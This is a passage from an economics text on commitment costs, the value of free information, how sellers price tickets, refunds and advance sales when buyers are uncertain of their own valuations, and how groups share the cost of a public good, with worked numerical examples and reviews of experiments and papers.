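In *The Effect of Future Availability of Information on Willingness to Pay*, Corrigan (2001) tested the theory by mailing a survey about Clear Lake, in northern Iowa, to 900 randomly chosen households in two lakeside towns. About 70 percent of those it reached replied. The survey asked residents whether they would vote for a clean-up that would cost their household a stated sum over five years. Some read that this would be their final chance to vote. Others read that if the vote failed, researchers would study the lake and residents would vote again after one year or five. Corrigan estimated an average willingness to pay of $1,152 among people with a single vote and $665 among those who might get another.

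The survey also varied how uncertain the result of the clean-up was. Some residents read that they would be able to see between 6 and 8 feet into the water, and others between 2 and 12 feet. Commitment cost should rise with uncertainty, so among people who might vote again, those given the wider range should have offered less. They offered more, $877 compared with $512, although the difference was not statistically significant. Corrigan suggests that the relevant uncertainty is about how much people will enjoy cleaner water, which the survey could not vary. That may be right, but it leaves the prediction without support. The survey's payments were also hypothetical.

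Kling and colleagues ran a real-money auction with 90 visitors to sports-card shows, using a 1983 baseball card with a book value of about $12. The auction was designed so that honest bids were in each person's interest. The 49 prospective buyers received $12 and bid $7.46 on average, while the 41 people given the card asked for $12.37. Each person then rated how hard it would be to buy or sell such a card later. Buyers expected more trouble selling than owners did, as the theory requires, but this difference disappeared among people who regularly traded at shows.

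Prices also varied with the ratings. Among people who thought the trade would be harder to reverse than to delay, buyers bid $5.84 and owners asked $13.33. Among those who thought the opposite, buyers bid $13.93 and owners asked $6.25, reversing the usual gap. The endowment effect does not predict this reversal. But *The WTP/WTA Disparity* (Kling, List and Zhao, 2003), an earlier version of the study, shows that the bids of $13.93 came from only seven people. Everyone also gave their ratings after naming a price, so some may have chosen ratings to fit it. And the theory predicts equal prices among people who rated reversing and delaying as equally difficult, yet in that group buyers bid $6.50 and owners asked $15.00.

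Another experiment is more convincing because the researchers changed the difficulty themselves. They gave 112 people an unopened pack of cards worth about $3 and asked for their lowest selling price. The average was $4.66 in the ordinary case and $3.23 among people who could buy the pack back a week later for the same price. Offering people a table at the next show, where they could try to sell the pack themselves, lowered the average only to $3.98, not a significant change.

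Bazzani, Caputo and colleagues (2017) studied this question with food in *Testing Commitment Cost Theory in Choice Experiments*. The conference version, *Testing commitment cost in food choices* (Bazzani, Caputo and colleagues, 2015), describes an experiment with 248 shoppers in a Bologna hypermarket. They chose among kinds of apple sauce, a novelty in Italy, knowing that one of their eight choices would be a real purchase. Shoppers who could return the sauce on their way out would pay an extra €0.96 for a local product and €1.14 for an organic one, compared with €0.53 and €0.80 for those who could not. Only one person returned anything. A promise of more information at the exit had no significant effect.

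Neither result tests the theory cleanly. The right to return a product is valuable only if the buyer might learn something in time to use it, and a shopper is unlikely to learn whether organic farming is worth €1.14 before reaching the exit. The return offer may simply have made the product seem trustworthy. The researchers also do not describe any chance to buy the sauce after hearing the promised information, and without one there was no reason to wait.

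Together, the experiments support the prediction about reversing a trade better than the one about delaying it, for which the best evidence is the hypothetical vote in Iowa. The possibility of delay still matters in survey design. Corrigan contrasts turning an empty commercial lot into a park, which can be done later, with saving a wilderness from imminent development, which can't. A survey about the park should mention that people could decide later, or its estimate will be too high, while a survey about the wilderness should make clear that they won't be able to.

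### When free information cannot hurt

The patient buyer who faces the same price before and after the rehearsal never does worse by waiting. I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. Suppose a person can choose an act a now, or first learn for free which of several reports e₁, e₂ and so on is true. Then

Σ P(eₖ) maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) ≥ maxₐ EU(a),

where EU(a | eₖ) is the expected utility of the act after learning eₖ. The right-hand side is what the person expects from choosing now, and the left-hand side is what they expect from choosing after the report. The proof is short. Someone who has heard the report can still do what they would have done without it, and will do something else only if that now looks better. The two sides are equal only if some act is best whatever the report turns out to be.

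At a price of 40, the opera buyer expects to gain 12 by deciding now and 24 by going to the rehearsal first. At a price of 15, they would buy whatever the rehearsal was like, so they expect to gain 37 either way. The theorem is about averages, so a particular report can still mislead. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

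Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, and Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, list the proof's assumptions. The person maximises expected utility, and their preferences do not change as they learn. The information costs nothing, and the same acts are available afterwards on the same terms. The states of the world do not depend on which act the person chooses. The person is also certain that they will revise their probabilities correctly and then choose the best act.

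The season ticket no longer meets the condition about terms once its price rises. If it costs 30 today and 60 after the rehearsal, the buyer gains 22 on average by committing and 16 by waiting. Terms can also change because other people learn something. If the households in the roof example first found out whose roof would fail, the owners of sound roofs would refuse to join a fund that pooled the losses. A seller who knows what the buyer has learned may also charge a different price. The theorem is about a person deciding alone, and Neth notes that it doesn't even apply to deciding whether someone else should learn more before choosing.

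The proof must use one utility function to judge the choice both before and after the information arrives, so it requires that the buyer's wants stay fixed. This excludes the mountain lover whose wants would change after a season of opera, a kind of case Neth explicitly sets aside.

Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem to show that people may refuse free information when their acts are linked to the state of the world. A good predictor of people's choices has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if they expected you to take only that box, and nothing if they expected you to also take an open box containing $1,000. Before you choose, the predictor offers you a free look inside the closed box. Some philosophers accept evidential decision theory, the view that you should judge an act by what it indicates about the world as well as by what it causes. A follower of this view who chose without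 looking would take only the closed box, since that choice is a sign that the million is there. After looking, they would take both boxes whatever they saw. Being someone who does that is a sign that the closed box is empty, so they turn down the look.

Neth argues against requiring people to be certain of their own future reasoning. Suppose the ticket costs 60 both now and later, and a buyer who skips the rehearsal will not buy and so loses nothing. The buyer suspects that the glamour of the evening might convince them that they like opera even if they don't. If m is the chance that this happens to a buyer who dislikes opera, going to the rehearsal is worth 16 − 24m. This is negative when m is above two thirds, so a buyer who trusts their own judgement that little maximises expected utility by skipping the rehearsal.

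## What sellers charge buyers who do not yet know their own valuation

So far the opera company's prices have been fixed. But a company sets prices based partly on what its customers know, so when a buyer learns more, the price can change as well as the decision to buy. Suppose the company is the only seller, provides the ticket at no cost, and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it price offer. Suppose also that the company and the buyer are risk neutral, and that the company knows how much the buyer has been able to learn about their own taste, but not what they learned.

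If the buyer already knows whether they like opera, the company can charge 20 and always sell, or charge 100 and sell with probability 0.4. It charges 100, which brings in 40 on average. An opera lover pays exactly what the ticket is worth to them and the other type of buyer doesn't buy, so neither gains anything. If the buyer knows nothing about their taste, the company charges 52 and the buyer accepts, again with an average gain of zero. A buyer with the right partial information about their taste can get the ticket for 20.

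| What the buyer knows | Price | Company's average takings | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they like opera | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Only the probabilities | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Something in between | 20 | 20 | 32 |

### How partial knowledge lowers the price

Suppose the buyer takes a test of their taste before the company sets its price. The test gives them a new probability of liking opera, and their estimate of the ticket's value becomes 20 plus 80 times that probability. For example, a buyer with a one in four chance of liking opera has an estimate of 40. The buyer will buy if their estimate is at least the price.

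Now suppose the test spreads the estimates so that the chance of an estimate of at least x is 20/x, from 20 up to some top estimate B. At a price of 40 the company sells half the time, and at 80 a quarter of the time. Every price from 20 to B brings in x × 20/x = 20, so the company has no reason to charge more than 20. The estimates must still average 52, because a test can't change how likely the buyer is to enjoy opera on average. This determines B:

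20 + ∫₂₀ᴮ (20/x) dx = 20 + 20 ln(B/20) = 52,

which gives B = 20e^1.6, or about 99. A top estimate above 100 would have been impossible, since the ticket is never worth more than that. With only two possible valuations, some test can produce any spread of estimates between 20 and 100 that averages 52, so this one is possible. The company would never charge less than 20, which every buyer will pay, so no test could do better for the buyer.

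A cruder test also helps the buyer. Suppose it identifies about 77 percent of opera lovers and no one else. The buyer then estimates the value at 100 with probability 0.307 and at 30.7 otherwise. The company earns 30.7 on average whether it charges 100 or 30.7. If it charges 30.7, the buyer gains 21.3 on average.

This setup comes from *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017), which allows valuations to follow any continuous distribution between 0 and 1. The paper proves that, for any such distribution, one of the best tests for the buyer lets the seller earn the same at every price in a range. The seller charges the lowest price in that range and always makes a sale. Other tests can be equally good for the buyer, but they all lead to the same price.

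The proof starts from an arbitrary test. Let π be the most the seller can earn when the buyer has taken it. No price x earns more than π, so the chance of an estimate of at least x cannot exceed π/x. The proof then replaces that test with a less informative one that makes this chance exactly π/x for every x from π up to a top estimate, chosen to keep the average estimate the same. The seller can still earn π by charging π and selling to everyone. The buyer gets all the remaining value, which is at least as much as they had before. The best test for the buyer is therefore the one of this kind with the lowest possible π, which is also the worst test for the seller.

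Roesler and Szentes consider a case where every valuation between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A fully informed buyer faces a price of 0.5 and buys half the time, so the seller earns 0.25 and the buyer gains 0.125 on average. With the test that is best for the buyer, the price drops to about 0.2 and the buyer's estimates are as high as about 0.87. The buyer then gains about 0.3 on average, and the seller earns about 0.2.

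The buyer in this account buys whatever the test result, so the test benefits them only by lowering the price. In the equal-likelihood case, about one buyer in five pays 0.2 for something worth less than that to them. Nobody loses with the opera ticket, because even the buyer who dislikes opera gets 20 from it.

### Whether a buyer can stay half-informed

The low price depends on the seller being indifferent among many prices, so even a small misunderstanding can lead the seller to abandon it. Libgober (2026), in *Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn*, considers a seller who knows which test the buyer took but disagrees about how likely each result is. Suppose the opera company thinks the top estimate of 99 has a probability of 0.21 instead of 0.202. It now expects to earn almost 21 by charging 99 and 20 by charging 20, so it raises the price to 99 and the buyer no longer gains anything.

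Libgober shows that the buyer can protect themselves with a test that makes high estimates rarer and gives the lowest one a positive probability. The price is higher than it would be without the disagreement, but the seller still always makes a sale. For the ticket, a simple version of the test would make the chance of each estimate above the lowest a tenth smaller than the level that leaves the company indifferent about raising the price. The company would then have to overestimate those chances by more than 11 percent to want to charge more. The price would be about 22, and the buyer would still gain 30.

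The problem is harder if the company cannot see whether the buyer has taken a test. Suppose learning about opera takes a little effort. A buyer who expects a price of 20 has no reason to make the effort, since the ticket is worth at least 20 to them. But if the company expects the buyer to be ignorant, it will charge 52. At that price learning is worth the effort, because a buyer who dislikes opera can avoid losing 32. If the company then expects an informed buyer, it will charge 100, and at 100 the buyer again has no reason to learn, so no single price is stable.

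In *Learning Before Trading*, Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021) analyse this problem for continuous distributions of valuations. They find that the seller must choose the price at random whenever the buyer learns anything. As the cost of learning falls towards zero, the outcome approaches the worst outcome possible if learning were free. When all valuations between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the price approaches about 0.715 and the buyer gains slightly more than 0.04, less than a third of what a fully informed buyer gains.

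The buyer's estimates in this bad outcome follow the same distribution as in the best outcome, where the price is 0.2. In both cases the seller would earn about 0.2 at any price in the range. If the seller can see what kind of test the buyer took, the price can be the lowest in the range. If the buyer learns in secret, the price must also give them a reason to have learned what they did, and only the higher price does so. Ravid and colleagues conclude that having information can be much better than having cheap access to it. They suggest this may help explain why experienced traders get better terms than novices, even when the novices could easily look up the same facts.

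The buyer could instead wait for the price before deciding whether to learn. *Extracting surplus by walking away from acquiring information* (Liu, Bernhardt and Câmara, 2023) begins with a buyer who can promise not to look into the good if the price is above its average value. An uninformed buyer would refuse such a price, so the seller won't charge it. The buyer can then use a test that often gives very high estimates of the good's value without leading the seller to raise the price above the average.

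If the buyer promises to refuse any test when the price is above 52, the crude opera test can identify about 99 percent of opera lovers, and everyone else has an estimate of about 20.6. The company earns 20.6 per buyer whether it charges 52 and sells to the 39.6 percent of buyers with good results or charges 20.6 and sells to everyone. The promise therefore lowers the price from 30.7 to 20.6. In an example from Liu and colleagues, where the good is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, the promise lowers the price under the best available test from 0.187 to 0.159.

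If the test were free, the buyer would gain by breaking the promise and taking the test at a price of 60. Liu and colleagues show that a cost of learning can make the refusal credible, because a buyer won't pay to investigate an offer that is probably too expensive. They compare this to a house buyer who skips the inspection at a good price, inspects at a middling one, and doesn't visit at a high one. Their result covers goods whose average value to the buyer is less than their value to the seller, so that nobody should buy without looking. With the opera ticket, by contrast, a cost high enough to stop the buyer from taking the test at 53 would also stop them at 51. They would buy without the test at that price, so the company could charge 51.

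*Robust Pricing with Refunds* (2018) suggests that a buyer can also commit to limited information by delegating the research to an employee or an algorithm. The seller would still need to know what the delegate will report, and the buyer would have to resist asking for more. *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* (2026) considers a buyer who instead commits to a fixed budget for a category of goods. The buyer's spending then does not rise with the price, so the seller has no incentive to raise the price. A budget may be easier to show to a seller than a limit on what the buyer knows, but it works better for goods that people buy in varying amounts than for a single ticket.

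### Selling before the buyer finds out

The company can avoid most of these complications by selling early. If it offers a nonrefundable ticket for 52 before the rehearsal, the buyer will accept as long as they don't expect a better price later. The company can announce a later price of 100, and the buyer has good reason to believe it because the company would want to charge an informed buyer that much anyway. Selling early earns the company 52 instead of 40. The company keeps the additional 12, which is the expected value of the ticket in cases where the buyer turns out to dislike opera and would otherwise have gone without one.

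Nocke, Peitz and Rosar (2010), in *Advance-Purchase Discounts as a Price Discrimination Device*, explain that selling in advance works whenever all buyers have the same expected valuation and everyone values the good at more than it costs to produce. If some buyers value it at less than that, the company may prefer to sell later. When a ticket costs c to provide, an advance sale earns 52 − c and a later sale at 100 earns 0.4(100 − c). Advance selling is better only if c is below 20, because above that level a ticket costs more to provide than it is worth to a disappointed buyer.

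A refund is another way to avoid serving them. Suppose the company sells the ticket in advance for 58 and will buy it back for 30 after the rehearsal. The buyer expects to get 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58, so they are just willing to accept. As with a deposit, the company could get the same result with an option, charging 28 now for the right to buy the ticket later at 30.

The company takes in an average of 40 with either contract. If the ticket costs nothing to provide, that is 12 less than the nonrefundable price would earn, because the refund leads disappointed buyers to return a ticket worth 20 to them and nothing to the company. If the ticket costs 30 to provide and the company avoids that cost when a buyer returns it, the refund contract earns 28 and the nonrefundable ticket earns 22. The buyer gains nothing on average in any of these cases.

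### What buyers know when they sign

A seller has another use for refunds when buyers differ in how much they know in advance about their own valuations. *Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 1998) gives the example of an airline whose potential customers are half leisure travellers and half business travellers. A leisure traveller values a flight at $600 for certain. A business traveller is equally likely to value it at $1,000 or at nothing, and learns which only shortly before departure. Carrying another passenger costs the airline almost nothing.

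If the airline waits until everyone knows their valuation, its best price is $600. All the leisure travellers and half the business travellers buy, so it takes in $450 per potential customer. It can instead offer two tickets in advance, one for $600 with no refund and one for $1,000 with a full refund. A business traveller would lose $100 on average with the $600 ticket, so they choose the refundable one. A leisure traveller gains nothing from either and, Courty and Li assume, takes the cheaper one. The airline takes in $600 from each leisure traveller and an average of $500 from each business traveller, or $550 per potential customer.

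| Airline's policy | Average takings per potential customer | Leisure traveller's gain | Business traveller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then charge $600 | $450 | $0 | $200 |
| Sell in advance at $500, no refund | $500 | $100 | $0 |
| Sell in advance at $600 with no refund, or $1,000 with a full refund | $550 | $0 | $0 |

Courty and Li describe an increase from almost $600 to almost $800 per traveller, but the higher figure is the average of the two ticket prices and ignores refunds. The airline gains $100 per potential customer. The same trips worth paying for are taken either way, so the whole gain comes from business travellers, who would have gained an average of $200 each if the airline had waited to sell until they knew their valuations. Those who fly may also regret their choice, because they paid $1,000 for a seat that the person beside them got for $600.

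Some buyers can keep part of the gain from trade, because the seller must stop them from choosing a contract meant for others. Courty and Li show this for business travellers who tend to value flights more than leisure travellers do, or who have the same average valuation but more uncertainty. The airline gives them an efficient contract, with a refund equal to the cost of carrying a passenger, so they fly only when the trip is worth that cost. It makes the leisure ticket less attractive to them by distorting its refund. A refund above the cost leads some leisure travellers to stay at home when they should fly, and one below the cost leads some to fly when the trip isn't worth it. These distortions are small if what travellers know in advance is a weak predictor of their eventual valuations.

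An early-purchase discount sorts buyers in a similar way with only two prices. Suppose half of the opera company's customers like musicals and have a 0.7 chance of liking opera, while the other half have a 0.1 chance. Their expected valuations are 76 and 28. The company can charge 76 before the rehearsal and 100 after it. The customers who like musicals buy early, and the others wait and buy only if they discover that they love opera. The company earns an average of 43 per customer, compared with 40 if it sells only after the rehearsal and 38 if it sells only in advance at 76.

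Nocke and colleagues show that such discounts are the best policy when buyers' expected valuations differ enough. They point out that the gap between the early and late prices is in effect a charge for learning one's valuation before buying, and that the seller chooses its size. When the ticket costs 30 today and 60 after the rehearsal, the company charges an extra 30 to buyers who wait to learn their valuation before buying.

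### When a refund earns the seller more

Many sellers offer neither a menu of refunds nor an early discount. *Screening Frontiers* gives a condition under which a single nonrefundable price is the seller's best option. Buyers who expect to value the good more must also be more uncertain about its value, relative to the value they expect. For example, one buyer might expect a value of 50, give or take 10, and another 100, give or take 40. A refund would then attract too many buyers of the first kind, who would often return the good, and value would be lost whenever someone returned a good they would have enjoyed. The seller could justify that loss only if refunds let it charge buyers of the second kind more, which they don't under this condition.

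If both buyers were uncertain by 10, the keener one would be proportionally less uncertain and the condition would fail. Economists often assume that uncertainty is the same size for everyone, and in that case a seller may do best by offering a range of option contracts. The airline example also fails the condition, because the leisure travellers have the higher average valuation and no uncertainty.

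Alaei and colleagues show that if there are n possible valuations, a seller who wants to offer refunds never needs more than n combinations of price and refund in the best menu. The opera company would need at most two, however many kinds of customer it had. The result assumes that buyers can be ranked so that those of a higher rank are more likely to have high valuations, and it covers only fixed refunds, not random ones. Alaei and colleagues also give efficient methods that a large online shop could use to calculate the best menu.

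Evidence from real sellers suggests that modest price differences may be enough. In *An Empirical Analysis of Sequential Screening*, Ghili used a pricing experiment with a low-cost airline in India to estimate how travellers' uncertainty changes over time. The estimates imply that the airline should commit to a 10 percent discount for people who choose their seats early. Hotels charge more for refundable bookings. In *Sticky price for declining risk*, Lacetera (2024) found that this premium stays at about 10 to 15 percent of the full price even as the check-in date approaches, and attributes this to guests overestimating how likely they are to cancel.

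### A legal right to cancel

Some buyers can withdraw from a purchase regardless of what the contract says. European Union rules, for example, let consumers cancel many purchases made at a distance. Krähmer and Strausz (2015), in *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights*, find that a seller facing such buyers does best by offering them all the same contract, whatever they know in advance, at least when a buyer who withdraws after learning their valuation ends up about as well off as if they had never signed. Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub (2020), in *The Scope of Sequential Screening with Ex-Post Participation Constraints*, identify exactly when this holds and when the seller should still offer different contracts to buyers with different expectations.

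Krähmer and Strausz conclude that the overall effect on welfare could be positive or negative, and the two examples illustrate why. If airline passengers could cancel for free, business travellers would all choose the $600 ticket and return it when they had no reason to fly. Once again, the airline would take in $450 per potential customer and each business traveller would gain $200 on average. But if the opera buyer could cancel for free, the company would raise the ticket price from 52 to 100, because only opera lovers would keep a ticket that cost more than 20. The buyer would still gain nothing, the company would lose 12, and a buyer who turned out to dislike opera would miss an evening out worth 20 to them.

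## Sharing a common cost before anyone knows who will benefit

A town that builds an unfenced park can't turn away people who don't pay, as an opera company can, so its residents have to agree on how to share the cost. Suppose the park costs 45 per resident, and each resident will value it at 100 with probability 0.4 or 20 with probability 0.6, independently of the others. These are the same numbers as the opera buyer's, so a risk-neutral resident who doesn't yet know their valuation would pay up to 52. If the town proposes a flat bill of 45, every resident expects to gain 7 and they all agree. The cautious buyer whose limit for the opera ticket was 48.4 would agree too.

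A large town won't get the park if it waits until residents privately know how much they value it and lets any of them block it. The park is still worth about 52 a head on average and still costs 45, but about 60 percent of residents won't agree to pay more than 20. The rest have reason to claim that they value it at 20 too, because one person's answer will almost never decide whether the park goes ahead. The town can therefore raise no more than about 20 a head.

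### Participation at three moments

Let vᵢ be resident i's valuation and uᵢ their gain from the arrangement, which is their valuation minus their payment if the town builds the park. At the stages that Holmstrom and Myerson distinguish, the participation constraints are:

- Ex ante: E[uᵢ] ≥ 0, averaging over everyone's possible valuations, including the resident's own.
- Interim: E[uᵢ | vᵢ] ≥ 0 for every possible vᵢ, averaging only over other people's valuations.
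- Ex post: uᵢ ≥ 0 for every combination of valuations.

Each constraint is stricter than the one above it. The flat bill of 45 satisfies only the ex ante constraint. Suppose a resident knows they value the park at 20 and will pay either 10 or 26, with equal probability, depending on what others report. They expect to gain 2, which satisfies the interim constraint, but a bill of 26 would violate the ex post constraint.

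Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, suggest three reasons for letting informed people refuse: the planner may want to respect what people already have, the law may protect their property, or the planner may be too weak to make them pay. Refusing here means blocking the park. If residents could refuse to pay and still use it, raising the money would be even harder.

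### A veto in small and large groups

Two neighbours can agree to share a cost even when each already knows their own valuation and either can refuse. Suppose a small park costs 90 and each neighbour values it at either 100 or 20, so it is worth building unless both value it at 20. If both report 100, they pay 45 each. If only one does, that neighbour pays 70 and the other pays 20. A neighbour who values the park at 100, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the other does too, gains 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 30 = 40 on average by being honest. Reporting 20 would lower their payment, but the park would not be built if the other neighbour also reported 20, so they would gain only 0.4 × 80 = 32 on average.

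With a third neighbour and a cost of 135, this no longer works. The park is now worth building if at least one of them values it at 100. A neighbour who values it at 100 but reports 20 still gets the park with probability 0.64, because one of the others may want it, and pays at most 20 for it on average. They gain at least 0.64 × 80 = 51.2 by lying. They could gain at most 31 by reporting honestly, even if neighbours who value the park at 20 gained nothing. So no system of payments can get the park built every time it is worthwhile.

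The same reasoning covers a group of any size. Let Q₁₀₀ and Q₂₀ be the chances that the park goes ahead if a particular resident reports 100 or 20. A resident who values the park at 20 will pay at most 20Q₂₀ on average. One who values it at 100 could pretend otherwise, so the town can charge them at most 20Q₂₀ + 100(Q₁₀₀ − Q₂₀). Weighting these limits by 0.6 and 0.4, and requiring the total to cover the cost, gives

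20Q₂₀ + 40(Q₁₀₀ − Q₂₀) ≥ 45(0.4Q₁₀₀ + 0.6Q₂₀), which means Q₂₀ ≤ 0.88(Q₁₀₀ − Q₂₀).

The difference Q₁₀₀ − Q₂₀ measures one resident's influence on the decision. If the town treats all residents alike, this influence is at most about 8 percentage points among 101 residents and 0.8 points among 10,001. The chance of getting the park is then at most about 10 percent in the smaller town and 1 percent in the larger one.

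Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved a general version of this result in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. They consider a yes-or-no decision that everyone must accept, where each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them and these values are independent. Under very mild conditions, the probability that the group reaches an efficient yes falls to zero as the group grows, even in an example where everyone knows in advance that a yes is efficient. Ledyard and Palfrey's model has two possible valuations, like the park example, and allows an exception when even the people with the lower valuation would accept an equal share of the cost. If the park cost 20 a head or less, nobody would block it.

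People who live near each other often want similar things, so independence may seem a strong assumption. Lehrer and Neeman's *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (2000) allows strong correlation between neighbours as long as people further apart are nearly independent. It requires the rule to be anonymous, meaning that the rule depends only on how many people give each answer. In a large group, the outcome then stops depending on what people want. Either almost nothing changes or some people have to accept a loss. Other economists had shown that a planner can use even slight correlation to carry out almost any decision, by adding bets about other people's answers to each person's payment. Lehrer and Neeman reply that the planner would need to know what each person believes about particular others, which is unlikely in a large group.

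They give the example of American oil fields, where several owners often drill into one reservoir. The owners generally agree that running the field as a single unit, or unitising it, would be more efficient. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first American discovery, as many as 60 percent of fields in Oklahoma and 80 percent in Texas were still not completely unitised. In case studies, Gary Libecap also found that property-rights reforms went more slowly when more people were involved and when their gains and losses were more uncertain. This fits the theory, though owners might hold out for a larger share even when nobody has private information.

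### Payments that reward honesty

The three neighbours can have the park whenever it is worthwhile if they commit before learning how much they value it. *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1979) showed how to design the payments. *Incentive-based Decentralization* (Pratt and Zeckhauser) calls them expected-externality payments because each person receives a payment equal to the average effect of their own report on everyone else.

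1. The neighbours agree to build the park if at least one of them reports 100, and to start from an equal share of 45 each. After paying that share, a neighbour is 55 ahead or 25 behind.
2. They work out how much each possible report is worth to the other two, on average. If one neighbour reports 100, the park is certain and the other two together gain 2 × 7 = 14. If that neighbour reports 20, the other two get the park only when at least one of them wants it, and together they gain 0.16 × 110 + 0.48 × 30 = 32.
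3. Each neighbour receives the amount that goes with their report, 14 or 32.
4. The other two split the cost of that amount equally, so the payments among the three always cancel out.

Combining these payments with the equal shares gives the final bills.

| Reports | Bill for reporting 100 | Bill for reporting 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All three report 100 | 45 | – |
| Two report 100 | 54 | 27 |
| One reports 100 | 63 | 36 |
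| Nobody reports 100 | – | 0, and no park |

The bills add up to 135 whenever the park goes ahead. A neighbour's report affects their own gain from the park and the amount they receive, but not what they pay towards the amounts the other two receive. Their gain from the park and the amount they receive together equal the average gain of the whole group, so they want the decision that is best for the group, and an honest report leads to it. A neighbour who values the park at 100 gains 44.2 on average by saying so and 42.4 by lying.

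Before learning their valuations, each neighbour expects to gain 12.4. They would expect only 7 from an agreement to build the park regardless of their valuations, because they would sometimes pay for a park that none of them much wanted. But a neighbour who already knows they value the park at 20 expects to lose 8.8. A person who knows their own preferences may expect to do worse under the mechanism than if nothing happened, a weakness that Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) point out in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*.

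A vote also works when there are only two possible valuations. Ledyard and Palfrey show that the decision is then efficient if the required number of yes votes is set correctly. Here one yes vote out of three is enough, and everyone pays 45 if the park goes ahead. Each neighbour again expects to gain 12.4, but someone who knows they value the park at 20 expects to lose 16 instead of 8.8. With many possible valuations, a vote would also not measure how strongly people felt.

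The expected-externality mechanism works only if people value money the same however much they have, and everyone knows the probabilities. Honesty is a person's best policy only if they expect others to be honest. Earlier schemes, such as Theodore Groves's, made honesty the best policy whatever other people said, but the payments generally didn't balance. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's basic result also assumes that people can't learn anything about others' valuations from their own. They call this assumption very restrictive, and show that a weaker one is enough when the number of possible valuations is finite.

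### Trade between two people

Myerson and Satterthwaite's main result concerns a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Both are risk neutral and know only their own valuations, which are independent and can fall anywhere within two overlapping ranges. The seller has reason to overstate their valuation, and the buyer to understate theirs. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that, without a subsidy, no bargaining procedure can both transfer the object exactly when the buyer values it more and satisfy the two traders' interim participation constraints.

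Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Efficient trade would produce an average gain of 1/6, but it would need an outside subsidy of at least that much. Without a subsidy, the best procedure transfers the object only when the buyer values it at least 1/4 more than the seller does. This still achieves about 84 percent of the possible gain, so a veto loses much less here than in the large town.

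If the traders commit before learning their valuations, the expected-externality payments achieve the full gain. Adding a fixed payment from the seller to the buyer can divide it equally, so that each expects to gain 1/12. Afterwards, a buyer who finds the object is worth nothing to them expects to lose 1/12, as does a seller who finds it is worth 1 to them. To keep every informed trader willing to take part, an outsider would have to cover both losses, which add up to the subsidy of 1/6.

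The impossibility depends on valuations being spread over a range. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's valuation is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, they trade exactly when trade is worthwhile. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that efficient trade is also possible if the traders are risk averse enough, or if their wealth affects their valuations enough. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. If so, many ordinary sales may avoid the problem.

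### The residents who lose

In the large town, almost any efficient scheme charges every resident about 45. The roughly 60 percent who turn out to value the park at 20 lose 25 each, and the other 40 percent gain 55 each. Charging more to those who value the park at 100 would reduce the losses, but they would then have a reason to report 20. The average bills for people who report 100 and people who report 20 can differ by at most 100(Q₁₀₀ − Q₂₀), which is close to zero when a single report barely affects whether the park is built. A visitor charge like Graham's for Yellowstone would need a fence, so the town would have to base bills on a rougher sign of how much a household values the park, such as whether it owns a dog.

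The agreement also depends on the disappointed residents continuing to pay. If they could drop out, the bill for each remaining resident would rise to 45/0.4 = 112.5. That is more than the park is worth to anyone, so those residents would drop out too. The town could avoid this by collecting the money before residents know what the park is worth to them, or by making the bill a tax.

It would also have to prevent a repeal. If the residents learned their valuations before construction began, about 60 percent would want to cancel the park, and they would win a majority vote even though the park is worth 7 more per person than it costs. Under the rule they would have chosen in advance, the park should go ahead if at least 31 percent want it, because at that share its average value reaches 45. A tax also applies to newcomers who signed nothing, and it is a separate question whether they are bound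 because they would have agreed.

### Residents who already suspect their valuation

People asked to sign such an agreement would rarely all be equally ignorant of their own tastes. Suppose the town divides as the opera company's customers did. Half the residents enjoy being outdoors and expect the park to be worth 76 to them, like the customers who enjoyed musicals. The other half are doubtful and expect it to be worth 28. A flat bill of 45 would leave the doubtful residents 17 worse off on average, so they would refuse to sign. If everyone must agree, the town can raise only about 28 a head. It can't charge the residents who enjoy being outdoors more, because they would claim to be doubtful too.

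A resident with probability r of valuing the park at 100 will accept a bill of 45 if 20 + 80r ≥ 45, or r is at least about 0.31. Agreement can therefore be unanimous even when residents have some idea of what the park will be worth to them, as long as the most doubtful resident sees nearly a one in three chance of valuing it at 100. The town should ask before people have formed much of an opinion.

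Negotiating the agreement can reveal what people suspect. A resident who argues eagerly for equal shares may reveal that they expect to use the park every day, and the others may then ask them to pay more. Crawford finds that revealing information this way can further limit what people achieve if they start bargaining after learning their private information. But he also shows that at least one procedure for choosing a mechanism lets informed people reach the same efficient outcomes as if they had committed beforehand, so the result depends on the negotiating rules as well as on when people sign.

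## Evidence on what people pay and promise before and after they know

The example of residents who would sign up for the park before learning what it is worth to them, but refuse afterwards, is hypothetical. Researchers have asked real people similar questions, mostly about health. If people's answers differ before and after they learn what a good is worth to them, they may be facing a different problem each time, as the homeowner does before and after the winter, or they may have misjudged one of the two problems.

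However cautious the opera buyer is, the most they would pay in advance should lie between 20 and 100. A limit below the average of 52 may be prudent, but a buyer who won't pay 19 is turning down a certain gain. In some experiments, people offer less for an uncertain prospect than for its worst possible outcome. Moon and Nelson (2015), in *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty*, found across seven studies that this happens when people name a price, but not when they rate how much they would enjoy the prospect, say how long they would wait for it, or choose between options. A buyer who is unsure what to offer might therefore do better to ask whether they would take the ticket at 20, then at 30 and so on, than to think of a figure.

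### What patients and insurance buyers would pay

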